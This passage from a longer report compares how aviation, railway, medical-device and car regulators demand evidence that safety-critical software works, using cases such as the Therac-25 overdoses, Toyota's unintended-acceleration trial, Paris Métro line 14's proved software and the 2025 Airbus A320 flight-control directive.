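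Rushby points out that MC/DC has two further uses. Both depend on writing the tests from the requirements while measuring coverage on the code. First, MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements. If the reverser requirement said only "on the ground", testers would have no reason to try the left wheels alone, and the coverage report would show a gap. Second, MC/DC exposes code that no test based on the requirements can reach. An unanticipated input might still run such code, even if it seems harmless. Rushby warns that a developer who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing, because DO-178B never stated the purpose of the MC/DC objective.

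DO-178C requires tests of how components pass data and control to one another, because good coverage of each component does not show that they work together. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, written by employees of a tool company, gives the example of one routine that calculates airspeed and another that displays it. Each could be correct, yet the pilot would see an old value if the display routine ran first.

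At Level A, the developer must also examine any machine code that does not correspond directly to the source code. The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, may have added it. This check and MC/DC are the only two objectives required at Level A but not at Level B.

### When a tool does the checking

No team could do all this by hand, so developers use software to generate code, measure coverage and search for errors. A fault in one of these tools could add an error to the aircraft's software or leave one undetected. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means establishing that it can be trusted. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) explains that a developer needs to qualify a tool when it automates, shortens or replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output.

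There are five qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool, such as a code generator, that could insert an error into Level A software. The least strict, TQL-5, applies to a tool, such as a program that measures coverage, that cannot insert an error but might fail to detect one. CrowdStrike's automatic checker failed in this way when it passed the faulty update. A verification tool may need a stricter level if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other checks.

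Developers qualify a tool for one project and one purpose. Qualifying it on one aircraft makes qualification on the next more likely but does not guarantee it. Zietsman explains that if the tool changes, the developer must work out which parts of the earlier evidence still hold and renew the rest. If only the tool's environment changes, the developer must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

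A compiler can introduce errors into a program, but qualifying the compiler takes so much work that developers usually test the compiled program thoroughly instead. This is one reason aircraft software needs so much testing.

### Proof in place of some tests

A test covers one set of inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every set. For the reversers, a developer could prove that Deploy is never true while both Left and Right are false. Testing all eight input combinations would work as well. Proof becomes valuable when the inputs are speeds, distances and times, which have far too many combinations to test.

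DO-333, another supplement to DO-178C, allows proof to replace some tests. The proof method must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. Pothon and Ochem consider almost all verification objectives candidates for proof, although developers must still test the program on the aircraft's actual computer. Pothon and Ochem also describe aviation's experience with replacing tests as somewhat limited.

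A proof usually covers the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program, which may not preserve the proved properties. Pothon and Ochem suggest writing those properties into the program as checks. The developer runs the same tests with the checks on and then off, and compares the results. Matching results are evidence that the compiler preserved the properties, but they don't prove it.

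### The Paris Métro's line 14

Some of the best evidence for the value of proof comes from railways. In the 1980s the Paris transport operator RATP was preparing SACEM, a train-protection system for the RER A line whose safety software ran to more than 60,000 lines. RATP became worried about the code and had engineers build a mathematical model of it. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the model revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system opened in 1989. The developers had followed a rigorous process, but it had missed these dangers.

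RATP used proof from the start for line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in 1998. Engineers wrote the safety software with the B method. They began with an abstract mathematical description of what the software had to guarantee and added detail in steps until a tool could translate it into the programming language Ada. At each step, a tool generated statements, called proof obligations, that had to be true for the more detailed version to keep the guarantees of the previous one.

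The result was 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada, though Bonvoisin gives 150,000 for the Ada. In *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (2014), a post to a system safety mailing list, Mentré reports 27,800 proof obligations. A computer proved most of them unaided, but engineers had to guide the proofs of 8.1 per cent, about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months. The software for the later Roissy airport shuttle had almost twice as much code, but engineers had to guide the proofs of only 3.3 per cent of its obligations.

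The proofs are a modest part of the work. For New York's Canarsie line, which also used B, Mentré reports that turning the safety requirements into mathematics took 28 person-months, while refining them into code, guiding the proofs and testing the functions took nine person-months each.

After the proofs for line 14 were complete, engineers found no bugs in the proved software during functional tests, integration tests, trials on the line or the years of service that followed. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes the software as still safe and reliable. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has an interest in the claim, and nobody built a second version without proof for comparison. Even so, finding no bugs in 86,000 lines of code is remarkable, and the trains have carried passengers without drivers since 1998.

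It is less clear how far the method extends. In *Design for Validation*, NASA's Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to suit it, as line 14's was. When RATP tried B on interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting train routes, it found the language too far from signalling engineers' normal skills. None of its suppliers used B for that purpose either, so it adopted a different proof technique.

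Proofs can also be wrong. A proof tool that relies on a false logical rule can accept a false statement. *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a post to the same mailing list, mentions later studies that found errors in about 20 of 274 rules, despite careful review by experts. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Line 14 is a strong example, but without that record there is no measured success rate for proofs.

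### Where railways, cars and medical devices ask for less

The standards for the other three industries also call for written requirements, planned tests and control of changes. They differ most from DO-178C in how strictly they require particular evidence.

EN 50716, the railway standard, contains tables of techniques graded by SIL. A developer who omits a "highly recommended" technique must justify the alternative. Formal methods are highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the standard encourages proof more strongly than DO-178C, which only permits it. EN 50716 is less strict than DO-178C about test coverage. It recommends the more demanding measures but does not require MC/DC, even at SIL 4. Its recommendations for SIL 3 and SIL 4 are largely the same, although the tolerable failure rates for those levels differ by a factor of ten.

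Part 6 of ISO 26262, the car standard, covers software and grades methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended". MC/DC is highly recommended only at ASIL D, the top level, and formal verification is never more than recommended. A manufacturer can choose a different combination of methods if it records why that combination is adequate. Unlike Level A, Part 6 does not require the developer to account for machine code that the compiler added.

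IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, requires the least technical detail. Manufacturers of Class A software must write requirements and test the finished software against them, but need not document its internal structure. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on the individual parts, and Class C adds a detailed design. No class requires a particular kind of code coverage or a formal proof. Manufacturers must link requirements, tests and risk-control measures, but need not trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it.

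The standard also lets manufacturers use existing software whose development records they do not have, such as an operating system. They must state what they need the software to do and, for the higher classes, check its published list of known faults for anything that could cause harm. This is practical for a small company that could not write its own operating system, but it also means that a Class C device can run software that was not developed under the standard.

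These differences do not show that car or medical software is less safe in use. A pump with a mechanical limit on its flow may depend less on its software than an aircraft does. There is also little direct evidence of what each extra duty achieves. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the practices these standards recommend improve the chances of success.

### Correct software that does the wrong thing

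Suppose the hypothetical aircraft lands lightly on a wet runway in a strong crosswind. The wings still carry much of its weight, and neither wheel switch stays closed for five readings. The pilot pulls the lever, but the reversers stay shut as the aircraft continues down the runway. Yet the software has met every requirement. It passed all four MC/DC tests, the links from requirement to code are complete, and a proof would only confirm that the software must keep the reversers shut in this case.

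An independent reviewer who compared the code with its requirements would find no mistake either. Somebody had to ask earlier whether the wheel switches are a good enough sign that the aircraft has landed, and answering that requires knowledge of runways and landing gear.

Rushby's finding that flight software fails because of its requirements, not its programming, fits this pattern. He had to rely on incident reports, supported by anecdotal evidence, because companies do not publish their internal data. The finding therefore suggests that the checks catch programming mistakes before the software enters service, not that aircraft programmers make none. Rushby concludes that DO-178B seems effective at eliminating these mistakes, though at great cost. He thinks the weak point is the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements. DO-178B already required evidence that the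 two agree, so more of the same evidence may not help much.

Rushby would rather apply safety analysis to the software requirements. The avionics company Rockwell Collins has reported that model checking is useful. In model checking, a program searches a model of the requirements for any situation that breaks a safety rule. This could find a contradiction between two requirements, or a case that the engineers forgot. It would find the wet-runway problem only if the model included light landings.

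He also suggests a runtime monitor, a simple separate component that checks a complex one during use and blocks its output if it is unsafe. A monitor on the reversers could use the aircraft's height above the ground to keep them from opening in the air, even if both wheel switches had failed. The monitor is so simple that its developers have a realistic chance of making it free of faults. But this kind of monitor only blocks unsafe actions, so it would not help on the wet runway, where the danger is that the reversers stay shut.

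RATP has begun to apply proof to whole systems for a similar reason. It wanted trackside and onboard equipment from different suppliers to work together on its metro lines, but some of the safety rules for combining them rested only on expert review. The suppliers had kept the reasons for these rules secret, and RATP feared that a future supplier might misread the rules. It therefore started a project with CLEARSY and Siemens to model the combined system and derive the rules formally. The proofs will still depend on assumptions about how trains, track and staff behave, which engineers have to check against the real railway.

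## Who examines the evidence and can refuse approval

The company that wants to sell a product also produces most of the evidence that its software is safe. In some industries an outsider has to accept that evidence before anyone can use the product, while in others outsiders might not see it until somebody gets hurt.

| | Who examines | Who pays | What they examine | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
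| Aircraft | The aviation authority, largely through the manufacturer's own engineers | The manufacturer pays those engineers; the European authority also charges fees | Plans, requirements, code, tests and the whole aircraft | The aircraft cannot enter service |
| Railway signalling (EU) | An independent assessor, then an authority | The supplier or the railway | The safety case and the evidence behind it | The system cannot go into use |
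| Medical devices (US) | FDA staff | Manufacturers, through fees, and taxpayers | Comparison with an existing device, or direct evidence of safety | The manufacturer cannot sell it, but may try another route |
| Cars (Europe) | A test organisation, then a national authority | The manufacturer | Sample vehicles, and documents on some electronic controls | The manufacturer cannot sell that type |
| Cars (US) | Nobody outside the company before sale | The manufacturer pays for its own tests | Whatever the manufacturer chooses, beyond the federal standards | Nobody can refuse in advance; recalls and lawsuits may follow |

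### Aircraft reviews in stages

When a manufacturer applies to certify a new aircraft, the authority first settles which rules apply and adds special conditions for features the rules don't cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will comply, which for software almost always means following DO-178C. Rushby describes reviews at set points during development, normally of the plans, then the requirements and code, then the tests, and finally the complete records. Reviewers check samples, and might trace the requirement for the thrust reversers through to the code and tests. If a link between them is missing, the developer has to supply it before the project can move on, so an authority seldom has to reject a finished aircraft.

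Many of these reviewers do not work for the authority. The FAA appoints "designees", experienced engineers employed by the manufacturer, to check compliance on its behalf. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, traces the practice to the 1920s and cites a 1993 congressional audit that found designees did 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work. In 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff. By 1992 there were 11, and more than 30 in some branches that dealt with the most complex systems.

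### The case for and against delegation

The simplest argument for designees is that the FAA could not afford to replace them. Downer thinks even unlimited money would not be enough, because people learn to judge a new design only by working on it. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the tests or to verify that it complied.

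Even a crude physical test depends on expert judgement. To certify an engine, testers fire dead birds into it at 200 knots. The pilots' union has questioned that speed, because aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replies that 200 knots puts the most stress on the fan blades, but the union doubts this reasoning. Certifying each engine requires settling many such disputes, which an outsider who only checks that the testers followed the procedure cannot do.

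Downer concludes that the FAA judges people because it cannot judge the technology. It can find out which engineers are competent and honest, and whether their colleagues have doubts about a design. Designees help because they hear gossip inside the company.

Critics can object that a designee answers to both the manufacturer and the regulator. Defenders reply that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does, because crashes ruin sales. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer that has staked the whole company on a new model has a strong reason to accept a little more risk, and engineers are rarely the best judges of their own work. Certification would also be unnecessary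 if self-interest were enough to ensure safety.

The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002) found that the designee system generally worked well and that the industry could not function effectively without it. But some designees had approved designs that broke the rules, including a conversion of passenger aircraft into freighters. These designees were mostly independent consultants, not employees of large manufacturers. Employees also made mistakes, but their colleagues usually caught them. Conflict of interest is therefore only part of the problem, since an engineer who works alone and has no large employer to please can do worse than one whose work other engineers review.

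Downer's solution has a weakness because judging people also takes experience, and the same study found that the FAA was short of it. In the two offices surveyed, staff turnover came to 115 per cent between 1993 and 2001, and more than half of the engineers had spent less than five years at the agency. Some FAA advisers were also reluctant to discipline bad designees for fear of being sued.

In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, in which the FAA authorises a unit within the company and the company appoints the unit's members. If Downer is right, this handed Boeing the part of the job that the FAA could do best. Boeing's unit handled the safety documents for the 737 MAX. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members again and ordered an outside review of the system. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) page lists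 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing, and the agency agreed with them all. Boeing had already reorganised the unit, but the panel thought managers could still punish its members through pay and layoffs.

A more recent test supports delegation, at least for routine work. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificate that each new 737 MAX or 787 needs before delivery. The FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued it, and returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The certificates also concern whether each aircraft matches an approved design, so the test does not show how well a company judges the design itself.

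### Railways: an assessor from outside the project

A European supplier of signalling software must write a safety case, a document that sets out why the system is safe and cites the evidence. An independent safety assessor then examines the safety case, hazard analysis, development records and tests. Under EN 50128, the assessor normally comes from outside the supplier. The authority may accept someone from inside only if that person is independent of the project and reports directly to the authority.

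The supplier or the railway still pays the assessor, so an assessor who wants more work has some reason to be lenient. But the assessor's salary and promotion do not depend on the project's managers, whereas a designee's may. Other approved bodies check the system against the EU's technical specifications, and a national safety authority decides whether trackside equipment may go into use.

This authority also relies heavily on other people's judgement. Under the EU's common method for assessing risk, once it has the assessor's report, it generally cannot demand further checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk. The railway or supplier may disagree with parts of the report, provided it records its reasons. A company changing an existing railway decides for itself whether the change is significant enough to need this assessment, so a company that underestimates a change could avoid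 the outside check that might have corrected the mistake.

### Medical devices: three routes to the market

The FDA's most common route, the 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be at least as safe and effective, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

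A device with no close equivalent can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then creates a new category for it, and competitors can later compare their own devices with it. According to MedDeviceGuide, makers of such devices previously had to use premarket approval, the most demanding route. It requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most devices in Class III, the highest risk class, still need premarket approval.

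Emergo by UL, a consultancy, searched the FDA's records for authorisations in 2025.

| Route | Authorisations in 2025 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,238 | 97.9% |
| De Novo | 27 | 0.8% |
| Premarket approval, new applications | 41 | 1.2% |

The FDA also approved 2,210 supplements to earlier premarket approvals, mostly for changes to devices already on sale. These figures exclude devices that need no review. The FDA estimates that 47 per cent of devices are in Class I and that 95 per cent of those are exempt, which comes to about 45 per cent of all devices.

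Some health software is outside this system because Congress decided in 2016 that it is not a medical device. This includes programs for hospital administration or general fitness, and most electronic patient records. It also includes some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently check the reasons for the advice. Software that analyses medical scans is still regulated as a device.

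FDA reviewers generally read documents about the software, such as its requirements, risk analysis, test results and known faults, rather than the code itself. If they decide that a device is not equivalent to the one the manufacturer chose for comparison, the manufacturer can submit better evidence or apply by another route. The number of reviewers may be falling. The FDA's device centre had 2,260 staff in 2024, and MedTech Dive cites a report that it has since lost about 22 per cent of them.

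### The Therac-25

A comparison with an older device can miss the one change that matters. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

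The FDA had required only a notification that the Therac-25 was equivalent to other machines on the market. But AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without explaining the number.

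The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and she finished the correction within that time. One part of the software registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part had already read the first entry and left the beam at X-ray strength.

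The patient felt something like an electric shock. The operator saw only "Malfunction 54" and a reading that the dose had been too low, so she pressed the key to continue. He had received roughly 100 times the prescribed dose and died five months later. In April the same error gave another patient at the hospital a fatal overdose. AECL had reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient, but the hospital's physicist and the operator then practised the correction until they could make it fast enough to reproduce the fault.

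The Therac-20 contained the same error, but there it only blew fuses, because the interlocks kept the beam off.

Canadian regulators had already written to AECL in November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, to ask for changes, including one that would stop operators from simply continuing after certain malfunctions. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three, and hospitals kept using the machines.

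The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and required AECL to submit a plan for correcting it. Its staff asked for a software test plan, and AECL replied that no single plan existed. While they were arguing over the corrections, a different software error led to an overdose in Yakima, Washington. According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA manager then wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. In February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. It also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

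The FDA had reached the same limit that Downer describes in aviation, but it responded by demanding a safeguard simple enough to check. A review before sale might have led to the same demand. A reviewer would probably have missed an error that depended on eight seconds of typing, but could easily have noticed that AECL had removed the interlocks and left the software out of its safety analysis.

The FDA later extended its procedures to software, and in 1991 it published guidance on the software evidence that reviewers should expect in a 510(k). Since 1997 its regulations have also required manufacturers to write down a device's requirements, review the design and test it, and FDA inspectors can check the records. This applies even to Class I devices if software automates them. Radiotherapy machines still use the 510(k) route, but manufacturers must now submit far more information about the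 software. Leveson and Turner note that a Canadian physicist had proposed going further by having an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, judged the FDA's follow-through weak and wrote that the agency still emphasised reporting accidents more than preventing them.

### Cars: approval in Europe, self-certification in America

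A carmaker can sell a type of vehicle throughout the European Union once one member state's authority has approved it. The carmaker chooses the authority and pays a test organisation, called a technical service, to test sample vehicles. If the rules require a safety analysis of an electronic control, the technical service also examines that analysis and may test how the system behaves when a part fails. It does not review all the software in the car. Because carmakers can choose between authorities, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. After Volkswagen's diesel-emissions fraud, the EU gave the European Commission power to check cars itself and to fine manufacturers.

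Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them after they go on sale and can order a recall. The federal safety standards mostly describe how a car must perform. One requires the engine to return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator, but does not require the carmaker to show how it developed or tested the software that controls the engine. ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, calls for such evidence, but it was not published until 2011.

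### Toyota in the courts

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Some drivers thought the cause was electronic, because a computer controlled the throttle. Congress wanted an answer, and NHTSA, which lacked the expertise, asked NASA for help.

NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault capable of opening the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents. They added that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. The Secretary of Transportation went further and announced that there was no electronic cause.

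The software came under scrutiny again in an Oklahoma court. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when it sped out of control and crashed. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's code with his team for about 18 months. They also had the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor, which NASA had not examined.

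Barr disagreed with NASA on several facts. NASA had understood that the main computer's memory could detect and correct a corrupted bit, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry lacked this protection. Toyota had said the program used at most 41 per cent of a memory area called the stack. Barr put the figure at 94 per cent, not counting some functions that could push it higher, and said an overflow could corrupt nearby data.

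His main concern was a single software task that both set the throttle and ran several of the protections against throttle failure. One corrupted bit could stop the task and leave the throttle open. When engineers stopped the task in a test car, the remaining protections did not always respond in time.

This showed only that software could have caused the crash. A corrupted bit in memory disappears when the computer restarts, so the wreck held no trace of one. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while her lawyers pointed to long skid marks as evidence that she had braked. NASA had looked for proof of an electronic cause, but the jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. On 24 October 2013 it found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could set punitive damages,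 and Toyota soon began negotiating settlements in hundreds of other cases.

Two weeks before the Bookout verdict, a jury in Los Angeles cleared Toyota over another fatal crash. The plaintiffs had blamed the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. Verdicts can differ because claims, witnesses and evidence differ, so they are an uncertain guide to what a carmaker must do.

### Approval in advance and liability afterwards

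In the Bookout case, Barr's team examined the code more closely than most products' code is examined before approval. The team had a reason to look for faults, enough money for months of work, and court-ordered access to the code. An FDA reviewer or a European technical service rarely has all three. A carmaker generally cannot cap by contract what it owes an injured driver, whereas CrowdStrike may be able to cap what it owes Delta.

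But the examination came six years after the crash. Toyota's code and much of Barr's analysis stayed confidential, so other carmakers could learn little from them, and the verdict set no software standard. Lawsuits also depend on a victim who suspects the software and can find lawyers willing to pay for experts. An authority that approves products in advance can ask every manufacturer for the same evidence without waiting for a crash or a lawsuit.

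By that test, aircraft and European railway signalling are clear cases of mandated assurance, because neither can enter service until an authority has accepted evidence about the software. The FDA's system qualifies for devices that need review, although most of them pass by comparison with an older device. European car approval qualifies only for certain functions. American cars do not qualify. Their makers must build safe products, but no law requires them to show anyone in advance that the software is safe. If their software has been reliable, advance approval cannot be the reason, and the case would count in favour of market pressure backed by recalls and lawsuits.

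## What happens after a failure in service

Advance approval misses some dangerous faults, so regulated industries also have procedures for products that fail in use. At their best, these procedures lead to corrections in every similar product after one company's failure, and eventually to a better standard.

### From a report to a binding order

In aviation the process starts with reports. Airlines and manufacturers must tell the authority about serious malfunctions, usually within a few days. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes and near misses in confidence. The American system for confidential reports grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place. United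 warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. NASA collects the reports because pilots might not confide in the agency that can suspend their licences. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot promptly reports.

An independent body then investigates the serious cases. In the United States this is the NTSB, which examines every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB cannot order anyone to make these changes. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives witnesses less reason to hide their mistakes.

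The aviation authority can order changes by issuing an airworthiness directive, which binds every operator of the aircraft it covers. It can do this before investigators have found the cause. The last step, changing the standard, is much slower. The FAA's new rule on system safety came more than five years after the second 737 MAX crash.

The other industries follow similar steps, but their investigations are less often independent and their corrections less often compulsory.

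| | Who must report | Who investigates | How a correction reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airlines and manufacturers | An independent body such as the NTSB | An airworthiness directive, without which the aircraft may not fly |
| Railways (EU) | Train operators and the companies that run the track | An independent national body, for serious accidents | The body makes recommendations, and the national safety authority can restrict or stop operation |
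| Medical devices (US) | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Usually the manufacturer, which the FDA can inspect | Usually a voluntary recall, though the FDA can order one |
| Cars (US) | Manufacturers | The manufacturer or NHTSA, and the NTSB for a few crashes | A recall with free repairs, which NHTSA can order |

A manufacturer can carry out a recall by taking the product back, repairing it where it is, or sending new software. A recall does not have the force of an airworthiness directive, since an American driver can ignore the recall notice and keep driving the car.

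### The Airbus A320 in 2025

The Airbus A320 shows how quickly the process can work. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' text on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

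According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, JetBlue used flight recorder data to trace the problem to the second ELAC, replaced the computer and reported the fault to the FAA. The French investigator BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched between the two ELACs.

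| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The nose drops, the autopilot corrects it and the crew divert to Tampa |
| 31 October | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 28 November | Airbus tells airlines to remove ELAC software version L104, and EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 29 November | EASA's directive takes effect, and affected aircraft may not carry passengers until airlines have corrected them |
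| 1 December | Airbus reports that fewer than 100 aircraft still need the correction |
| 29 January 2026 | The NTSB publishes its preliminary report |
| 8 July 2026 | EASA replaces its directive with a clearer one that still bars L104 |

Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. The authorities acted because of what might happen next time, rather than because of the 100 feet of altitude lost. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) describes the worst case as the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, moving violently enough to exceed the strength of the structure.

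Airlines could comply in days because they already had a safer version of the software. Industry sources told The National (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft only needed to return to the previous version, L103+, although hundreds might need new hardware. Reinstalling the old software took a few hours at most, and airlines could do it between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft it covered needed the change, at three hours of labour each. The agency skipped the usual public consultation because of the danger.

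### Whether solar radiation was the cause

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) to airlines described a weakness in ELACs running L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares".

This explanation of the JetBlue incident has not held up. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found the reference to intense radiation puzzling, because levels on 30 October were normal for that altitude. The big increase came on 11 November, when radiation at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. A320s were still flying with L104 that day, yet *A320 groundings* (2025), from the consultancy newsletter Visual Approach, reported that no similar upset was known. This is weak evidence, since a brief upset might never have become public.

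Ordinary radiation is still a plausible cause. High-energy particles from outside the solar system reach aircraft all the time, and one of them can change a stored 0 to a 1. The space physicist Matthew Owens raised this possibility in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025).

Older software can protect a computer from a particle if it handles the resulting errors better. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that engineers expect such errors and design systems to survive them. Several computers can do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Software can also keep three copies of each critical value and use the other two to repair a damaged one. Daniels and his colleagues did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did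 not check and that lacked enough software protection. He says this is a guess, because Airbus has released no further details.

EASA's July 2026 directive still lists only a "malfunction" of the ELAC as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's published text mentions a concern about the ELAC software's design and describes the investigation as ongoing.

Airbus could make the aircraft safer without knowing what caused the JetBlue incident, because airlines could return to the earlier software. The cause may never be known. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently after one of its computers produced a false angle-of-attack reading. Investigators thought that radiation might have changed a bit in that computer, but the exact cause is still unknown, according to Astronomy. Writing a better standard is harder when the cause is unknown. Other manufacturers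 should check how their software handles corrupted data if a stray particle caused the JetBlue incident, but they should check something else if the switch between computers caused it by itself.

### Failures that nobody notices or reports

Many software failures are much harder to see than the one that led to the A320 process. That process began because 22 people were hurt, a recorder showed which computer was at fault, and the airline had a duty to report the failure.

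On Britain's Cambrian Coast railway line, a signalling computer restarted one evening in October 2017 and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. The signallers' screen wrongly showed that the limits were in place. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the next morning a train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. A driver revealed the fault by reporting that the information on his display was wrong.

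Failures of medical devices are even harder to identify. Their users are often already ill, so a doctor may attribute a death to the disease when an infusion pump gave the wrong dose. A nurse may blame herself for a setting that the software changed. Even when staff suspect the device, they may fear a lawsuit or see little benefit in reporting it. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by congressional auditors in the 1980s that the FDA knew of less than one per cent of the deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals.

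At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA but hospitals did not. The physicist in Tyler recalled asking AECL, after the first overdose there, whether other patients had been overdosed. He said the company told him it knew of none, although it had already dealt with the overdose in Hamilton. If hospitals had been able to see each other's reports, he would not have had to rely on AECL's answer.

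A 1990 law made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors and patients still do not have to. For years the FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries of certain malfunctions outside its public database. After Kaiser Health News drew attention to the practice in 2019, the FDA ended it and released records of about 5.7 million incidents.

People in aviation sometimes miss warnings too. The captain whose Lion Air crew survived the first MCAS failure left the most important details out of his written report, and the aircraft crashed the next day. Three passengers from flight 1230 are now suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault in these computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. This has not been proved in court, but if it is true, the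 process should have started before anyone was hurt.

An airliner carries recorders, a trained crew and often more than a hundred witnesses, while a hospital pump has at most a nurse nearby. Pump failures are therefore more likely to go unreported, so a low number of reported failures is much better evidence of reliability for aircraft than for medical devices.

### Corrections that introduce new faults

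Airbus had designed the L104 update to protect the A320 against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* was astonished that the developers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". It is unclear who the developers were, since Thales reportedly said that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

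A change can cause problems far from the lines a programmer edits. New code may take time or memory that another function needs, or use a value that the old code never had to protect. The old tests will still pass if none of them covers the new combination. Rechecking everything a change could affect takes time, and the known fault stays in service meanwhile.

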